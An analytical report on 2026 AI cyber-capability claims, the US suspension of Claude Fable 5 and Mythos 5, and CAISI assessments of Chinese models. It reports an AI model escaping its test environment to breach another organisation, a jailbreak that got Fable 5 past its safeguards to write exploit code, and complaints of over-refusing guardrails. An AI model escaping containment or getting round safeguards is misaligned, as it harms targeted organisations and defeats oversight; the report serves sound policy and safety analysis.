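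Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears were "looking overstated" by late May. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was confirming which ones mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, said most threats still didn't involve AI.

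These opinions support Lewis's argument that Mythos added less danger than officials suggested. They come from people who know how attacks work, but Reuters didn't report a new test, and a quiet month during a limited release proved little. The same early-access researcher said Mythos could find more flaws with simpler instructions than older models needed. That could help unskilled attackers a lot, even if experts gain little.

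There was also some evidence that criminals were already using AI in this way. Google announced on 11 May that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale. This made the general danger more credible, but it also meant that criminals could do some of this without access to Mythos, so Mythos itself added less danger.

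Epoch notes that some people thought GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch responds that those comparisons often used the weaker early version of Mythos or tests that both models had nearly mastered. The safe launch of GPT-5.5 is therefore some evidence against the most extreme predictions, but it doesn't prove that a public release of Mythos would have been equally safe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, lowered his estimate of the damage such a release would have caused, because he thought defenders would have reacted to the emergency.

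### The July breach

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that an AI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and entered another organisation's working network. Booz Allen sells cyber security services and has an interest in making such attacks sound alarming, but the breach showed that an AI system could complete an attack on a real organisation without a person directing each step, which UK AISI's simulations couldn't show.

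The breach gave anyone who had dismissed the cyber range results as irrelevant outside the laboratory a good reason to reconsider. It doesn't show that Anthropic's claims in April were right, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and the attack came three months later. It also doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, since a successful break-in is much more likely to become public than a failed one.

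Booz Allen also mentions an espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work. Anthropic reported it in autumn 2025, months before the Mythos announcement. The two cases suggest that the danger from AI hacking was real, but didn't begin with Mythos and wasn't limited to it.

### Which claims held up

UK AISI's tests, Mozilla's repairs and Epoch's analysis largely supported Anthropic's claim about the model's capability without safeguards. All three suggest the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. The comparison with "all but the most skilled humans" is plausible for that work, though the number of serious flaws was hard to verify. Bessent's claim about powers of x and Lyons's claim about a revolution in warfare went beyond the published evidence, and the model's ability to beat active defenders remained untested.

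What ordinary users could get from Mythos was also untested in April and May, because they couldn't buy it. Cisco's security chief told Reuters that Mythos had fewer guardrails than earlier models, so experience with the partners' version is weak evidence about a public product with stronger safeguards. An executive at the security company Rubrik said at the 14 May event that such models would give "any citizen in the world" with internet and AI access the tools of a nation state, "with no training". That claim was inflated, since neither public access nor the effect on beginners had been shown. The June jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which was on public sale, raised the question again.

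Early warnings overstated how much danger Mythos added. The model probably made it easier to turn flaws into attacks, but officials often talked as if the danger had arrived with this one model, when criminals were already using AI and GPT-5.5 had similar skills. The size of the added danger remained unknown because UK AISI and Epoch measured what the models could do, not how much more an attacker could achieve with Mythos than with the next-best tool.

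## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public in April 2026, but on 9 June it put a closely related model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. On 12 June the US government restricted both models after hearing about a jailbreak of Fable 5.

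### From release to shutdown

Officials knew that Fable 5 was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking skills at once. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government hadn't objected. That account fits better with the executive order of 2 June, which has no approval step.

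Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading developer's models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

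The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. In Herrera and Nolan's account, Anthropic could have fixed the jailbreak instead. But it didn't announce a fix until 18 days later, so a 90-minute deadline probably left withdrawal as its only option.

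Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter requiring a licence for foreign users arrived that afternoon, and the company turned both models off for everyone.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives Lutnick's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline worldwide |
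| 14 June | More than 80 security executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

### What officials knew when they acted

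The government is known to have relied on Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first account, a statement of 12 June, made the finding look less serious. It described a demonstration that found "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and didn't mention any exploit code.

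Lutnick's letter didn't describe the jailbreak. He cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, but The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

None of these accounts mentions a government test of Amazon's finding before the letter went out. An agency may have run one in secret, although officials had only about a day between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter. A day would have been enough for a rough check. On 12 June Anthropic was already reporting that it had compared the results with what other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do, and government testers could have run the same comparison.

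CAISI became involved before the controls ended. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate three weeks earlier. They could still have reproduced the jailbreak, because strong safeguards can have a small gap. This account also comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to quote the most favorable part of the review because its product had just gone back on sale.

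Lutnick's public statement was less specific. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes Lutnick's post that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He didn't say what they had analysed or what result would have led them to refuse approval. Anthropic's account of CAISI's work covers the safeguards but not whether CAISI also compared Fable 5 with weaker models, which was the main point in dispute.

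### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. It says many less capable models found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 (a Chinese model) and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, and it names eight, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

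Anthropic's argument is about marginal risk. It accepts that the researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. But it calls the jailbreak narrow and says the task was routine defensive work, which the safeguards covered only because Anthropic had deliberately set them to refuse many harmless requests. If a criminal could get the same help from Haiku 4.5, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what he could already do.

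Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, went further than Anthropic. She wrote in a post for the company that the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail at all, because they had asked for ordinary defensive help. That goes too far, since Fable 5 did something its safeguards were set to block, which makes the technique a jailbreak even if the result was harmless.

Moussouris is still the most useful outside witness because she had read the report. Anthropic gave it to her, but she said the company wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she explained that the researchers had used known flaws and code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. The report discussed no new flaws in real software, and she thought the government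 had misread it.

Other specialists agreed with her. The 80 or more people who signed the letter of 14 June included security leaders from Nvidia and Adobe, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported similar views from dozens of practitioners. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. These are informed opinions and one demonstration, and none of them independently repeats Anthropic's comparison. Many of these specialists also want to use such models in their own work.

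Amazon's tasks also seem to have been too easy to separate the models, since every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, and repeating the comparison wouldn't fix that. If Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5 both found every easy flaw, but Fable 5 found 60 per cent of the hard ones and Haiku 4.5 found 5 per cent, a test made up of easy flaws would show no difference between them. The known flaws may also have been in some of the models' training data. Anthropic's results therefore show that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that the other models couldn't produce, but they don't show what a skilled attacker could have done by using the same bypass on harder targets.

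Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* took the results as support for the argument that Anthropic had oversold its Mythos-class models. The results are weak evidence for that, because Amazon's tasks were much easier than UK AISI's cyber ranges, which did show a gap between the first Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6.

A government official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. He was talking about what Mythos could do without safeguards, while Anthropic was talking about what came out when someone bypassed them, so they could both be right. To connect the two claims, testers would have had to use the bypass on difficult, unrepaired software and compare the results with those of GPT-5.5, but nobody has published such a test.

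According to Gold, the government was concerned that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 Mythos-level capabilities. On the public evidence, that claim was inflated. Amazon had shown that a user could get past one safeguard to obtain help that other models also gave. Officials may have known more than they published, but Lutnick's letter contained no evidence that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 those capabilities.

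A narrow jailbreak could still have been a sign of a worse one. Suppose officials had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Fable's safeguards had a serious hole. If there was such a hole, researchers would have had perhaps a 90 per cent chance of finding at least a minor jailbreak within three days. If there wasn't, the chance might still have been 60 per cent, since Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks. Amazon's finding would then have raised the probability of a serious hole from 10 to about 14 per cent. That increase would justify more testing, but it is a weak basis for a worldwide shutdown.

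### Competing explanations of the order

Officials said they acted because Anthropic wouldn't deal with a security problem. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had in substance called the jailbreak "not serious" and refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Lawrence says the government had told the company to expect Fable 5 to be the first test of the new executive order.

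The concern was probably sincere. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if its warning damaged the company. Other companies had called too. Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that suited it, so he did not believe every warning about its models.

The jailbreak explains only part of the order. The government also restricted Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Getting around Fable's safeguards gave nobody access to Mythos 5. Barring foreign users was also an odd response, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as easily. In Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, called the order "not well thought-out" because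 it even barred Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from research and development.

These features make more sense if officials were worried about who had access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying the government suspected a China-linked group had used the model. This would fit the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence. However, Albergotti couldn't establish which group or how it gained access, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

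Herrera and Nolan describe a Washington Post report of a longer dispute over access. Some weeks before the order, Anthropic showed the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and officials approved it. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

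According to the Post, this damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. If so, the NSA failed to get them in time, and Amazon's report gave the government a reason to impose them a few days later. Gizmodo advises some caution about the story because it relied on anonymous sources and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. Amazon's call looks less important if the government was already planning to act.

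The NSA's earlier push can be reconciled with the claim that the government had approved Fable 5, or at least hadn't objected, because "the government" here means several agencies. One could have tested the safeguards and been satisfied while another wanted to stop the release.

A third explanation is that officials were punishing Anthropic for the dispute with the Pentagon that led to its designation as a supply chain risk in March. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic had insisted on exceptions. The administration had never before given an American business this designation, and it also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models.

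Wang and Gewirtz compare the June order with China's treatment of Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba. In 2020, Chinese authorities cancelled the share sale of Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, after Ma publicly criticised the country's regulators. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when the US government acted against it. Wang and Gewirtz think the United States came close to harming a technology leader "seemingly out of spite", but they also blame the heads of AI companies for making panicked claims without a plan for working with the government.

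The comparison shows that a government can use regulation as punishment, but there is little direct evidence that it did so in this case. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, though an official taking revenge would also deny it. The improving relations between Anthropic and the government are stronger evidence against punishment. Anthropic had worked with the security agencies on the release of Mythos in April, and Reuters reported that parts of the government were softening towards the company when the order came. The controls also ended after 18 days, which would be a short punishment.

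The government's treatment of OpenAI also counts against revenge as the main motive. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But OpenAI agreed, so nobody knows whether officials would have sent it a similar letter if it had refused.

The most likely explanation combines these motives. The security agencies already distrusted Anthropic's control over access to Mythos, Amazon's report gave them an urgent reason to act, and Anthropic's reply that the jailbreak was minor sounded to officials like a refusal to cooperate. These factors are enough to explain why they acted. The Pentagon dispute may have made them less patient, which may help explain why they gave the company 90 minutes.

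### The terms of release

The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 first. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter of 26 June in which Lutnick found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners. The department dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter didn't mention restoring Fable 5, according to *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models Fable 5* (Geo News, 2026). Officials released Mythos 5 four days before Fable 5 even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, which again suggests that they cared a great deal about who was using the model.

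Fable 5 returned with an improved version of the classifiers Anthropic already used, which are small AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. The new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, this change did little for security. Requests that the filter blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. An attacker may therefore still get the exploit, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop him. The filter is useful only if the bypass could also have unlocked skills that Opus 4.8 lacks, which Anthropic denied.

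Tom's Hardware also pointed out that the filter detects one known technique but does not change the model's abilities. It does not protect against undiscovered techniques. Officials had reportedly wanted safeguards that no one could get around, but Herrera and Nolan write that many specialists know of no way to build them, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible. The government therefore settled for much less than it had reportedly asked for.

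The filter wrongly blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a rate. Suppose that programmers send a million requests a day and 100 come from attackers using the technique. If the filter catches 99 of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest, it will stop about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each attack. Even before the ban, users had complained that Fable 5 refused too much, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder people defending networks while the flaws remain in the software.

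Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help them test.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
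- It will work with other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* quotes Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". It is unclear how much of this resulted from the export-control order, because Anthropic had been working with official testers for nearly two years and says that its promises combine existing work with new proposals. The executive order's voluntary framework also included early access.

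Anthropic also wants a common scale for jailbreaks and has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find out about. The first criterion is marginal risk, which Anthropic and the government had disagreed about.

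The result would depend on how the four scores are combined. Suppose a jailbreak is simple and widely known but gives no new help, and so scores 1 out of 10 on the first two criteria and 9 on the other two. Its average is 5, which sounds moderately serious. Multiplying the scores and taking the fourth root gives 3, because this method gives low scores more weight. A plain average would be a poor choice, since a jailbreak that adds nothing should probably rank low however easy it is to use.

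The Commerce Department kept all its legal powers when it lifted the controls, and it can impose a licence requirement again by sending another letter. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks of its models. In its announcement of 30 June, the company said governments still had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

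## Official US assessments of Chinese models

Officials can also mislead the public by making a model look weaker than it is. US officials may be tempted to understate a rival country's models, because a large American lead reflects well on American policy. Suppose the US government holds back an American model so that criminals can't use it for hacking, and officials say Chinese developers are eight months behind. If a Chinese company gives away an equally capable model after four months, defenders have only half the time they expected to prepare.

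President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST. CAISI published its first report in September 2025 and four more by the end of July 2026, the last of them with UK AISI:

| Date of report | Models | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
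| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | A "modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, still behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released 6 months earlier, and in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber skills well below the leading US models but above GLM-5.2 |

### How CAISI reached eight months

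DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) ran it on nine benchmarks in five fields and compared it with American models:

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
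| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on all three mathematics tests and one of the science tests. Most of its deficit came from the cyber puzzles, PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) and the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles. The cyber score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the puzzles.

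CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from all the right and wrong answers. In CAISI's version, the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

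This lets evaluators compare models that took different tests. Suppose one invented model, Alder, solves 80 per cent of an easy test and another, Birch, solves 40 per cent of a hard one. Those scores alone don't show which is better. But if a third model solves 80 per cent of the easy test and 20 per cent of the hard one, it is level with Alder and behind Birch, so Birch is the strongest of the three. CAISI built its scale this way from 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

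On that scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

CAISI then converted the difference in ability into a difference in time. If the best American models improve by 15 points a year on some scale, a Chinese model that is 5 points behind is 4 months behind (5/15 of a year), and one 10 points behind is 8 months behind. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the 10-point gap becomes 4 months, although the Chinese model is just as far behind in ability. A reader therefore needs to know how fast the leading models are improving to judge from a lag in months how much weaker a model is.

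The eight-month estimate comes from DeepSeek V4 performing about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. CAISI gives DeepSeek's score a margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, a 28-point error would change the estimated lag by only about two weeks. But the margin doesn't cover the effect of choosing different benchmarks, which could be much larger.

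The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. DeepSeek V4 doesn't fit that assumption well, since it was ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and far behind it in cyber skills. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, so the one abstract reasoning benchmark could move the total more than any single mathematics test. DeepSeek V4 would have been much less than eight months behind in mathematics alone, and might have been more than eight months behind in hacking.

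### Private tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI attributes part of the difference between those results and its own to its use of tests that the models couldn't have trained on.

Training on test questions can hide a large gap between a model and the frontier. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of the tasks in a public benchmark without having seen the answers, but a quarter of the answers were in its training data. It gets that quarter right and solves 60 per cent of the rest, so it scores 70 per cent. If frontier scores rise 15 points a year, the extra 10 points can hide a lag of eight months.

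GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an example of the pattern CAISI meant. Z.ai said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model trailed the older Opus 4.6 by 4 percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified, where it scored 75 per cent, and by 18 points on the private PortBench, where it scored 42 per cent.

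*How far behind are open models*, an independent analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern across many more tests. It used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. The lag was 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones. The analysis also gives reasons why private tests could exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty setups can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models on its own cloud servers, and checked its setup by reproducing some of the developers' published results.

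Outsiders still have to trust CAISI about PortBench. When it published the DeepSeek V4 report, it had promised a full description of the test but not yet published one. CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them after seeing which ones made DeepSeek look bad, but an agency can also design a test that happens to suit American models. ARC-AGI-2 is a partial check because a private foundation built it. However, its questions may have reached a few third parties, and the LessWrong analysis suggests that this may have helped closed models.

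Contamination can't fully explain DeepSeek V4's poor results, because the model also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. It may be worse at long, multi-step tasks, or it may have needed a different agent program. CAISI used the same program for every model, which makes the comparison consistent but may suit some models better than others. Small changes in setup can matter. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower until CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai.

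### Why other estimates are shorter

Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That is about half of CAISI's figure, but the two organizations disagree much less about how good the models are. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released in April, scores 151.6, just above GPT-5's 150. CAISI similarly found that DeepSeek V4, released the same month, was about as good as GPT-5.

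Part of the difference comes from how Epoch and CAISI count time. Suppose an American model scores 150 in August, a better one scores 154 in November, and a Chinese model scores 151 the following April. The Chinese model has matched a model released eight months earlier, but the best American model has been better than it for only five months. Epoch would count five months, while CAISI, using the method from its comparison with GPT-5, would count eight.

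Epoch also has a generous rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. It recalculates the scores many times with randomly resampled data, and counts the open model as level if it wins in at least 5 per cent of the runs. If Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag would be six months. Epoch warns that its own figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and American companies sometimes withhold their best models.

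UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which covers only cyber skills, reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network used to test Mythos, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been among the best models for hacking. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it didn't adjust its methods to get the most out of them.

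Public leaderboards give a shorter lag for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis that includes public tests such as GPQA. On it, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, whereas CAISI put it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Even when the lag is short, the gap in ability can be sizeable. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

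| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 on public and private tests in five fields | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on public and private tests | 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on cyber tests | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January on many benchmarks | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
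| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models on 17 benchmarks | 8–10 on private tests, 4–6 on public tests |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October 2026, that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, is 6 to 7 months behind in cyber skills.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is therefore at the high end, but others using private tests got similar results. The estimate looks sound as a measurement of DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's tests, but it would be inflated as a claim about every skill or every Chinese model. Two months later, CAISI published a shorter lag for GLM-5.2.

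### The choice of models for comparison

CAISI's findings on cost depend heavily on which American model it chose. In September 2025 it reported that one US model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) misreported this as DeepSeek costing 35 per cent more. The correct figure is about 54 per cent (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54), so the article understated the difference.

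In its cost comparison for DeepSeek V4, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. This comparison is reasonable for a buyer looking for the cheapest model of that quality. But UK AISI compared DeepSeek V4 with Claude Opus 4.5, which had similar results on AISI's short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 cost 28 cents. Someone who read only CAISI's report could badly underestimate how attractive DeepSeek's price was to customers of the most expensive American models.

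The choice of models also matters when comparing political bias. NIST's September 2025 release said DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates from one such comparison, in which DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 12 per cent of its Chinese answers and 5 per cent of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The ratio sounds worse than the rates, although even 5 per cent is a lot for a product that answers millions of questions. MeriTalk points out that CAISI's comparison left out Grok, a model from the American company xAI that others had found to generate misinformation.

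### What officials made of the results

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the September 2025 release that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". That was true of hacking but not of general knowledge. In scores CAISI published in December, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40 per cent of the tasks on Cybench, a cyber benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 89 and 89.8 per cent respectively. DeepSeek V3.1 also beat Claude Opus 4, another American model in the comparison, in mathematics.

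*The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025) called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the models. But the release didn't allege either. It reported that outsiders could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times as often as those built on leading American models. It also reported that, after a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94 per cent of malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the US models. The political language around these results gave readers a reason to distrust them but doesn't make the measurements wrong.

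CAISI's own wording sometimes played down Chinese progress as well. Its December report called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That is fair for most of the benchmarks, but on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 per cent to DeepSeek V3.1's 36.7, closing nearly half the gap with GPT-5. It also beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. The GLM-5.2 report was more careful, using "probably" for claims that the tests couldn't settle and stating which benchmarks were private.

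Journalists also exaggerated. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that, according to CAISI, Chinese models were losing ground, but CAISI's report says the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which describes a steady lead. The other studies disagree about the trend, with the LessWrong analysis finding a growing gap after January 2025 and UK AISI finding a shrinking one in cyber skills.

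Officials can also leave a false impression by publishing nothing. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former leader of the State Department's AI diplomacy, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. According to the LessWrong analysis, open-weight models were closest to the leading models at that time. By the time CAISI published its first report, OpenAI had released GPT-5, and the government had missed the chance to report on DeepSeek when it was most competitive.

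### How dangerous a lagging model can be

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best American models. Kimi K3 couldn't produce the most serious kind of exploit, which lets attackers run any code they choose, on any of 41 tasks. The leading models did so on 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading models averaged 28.5.

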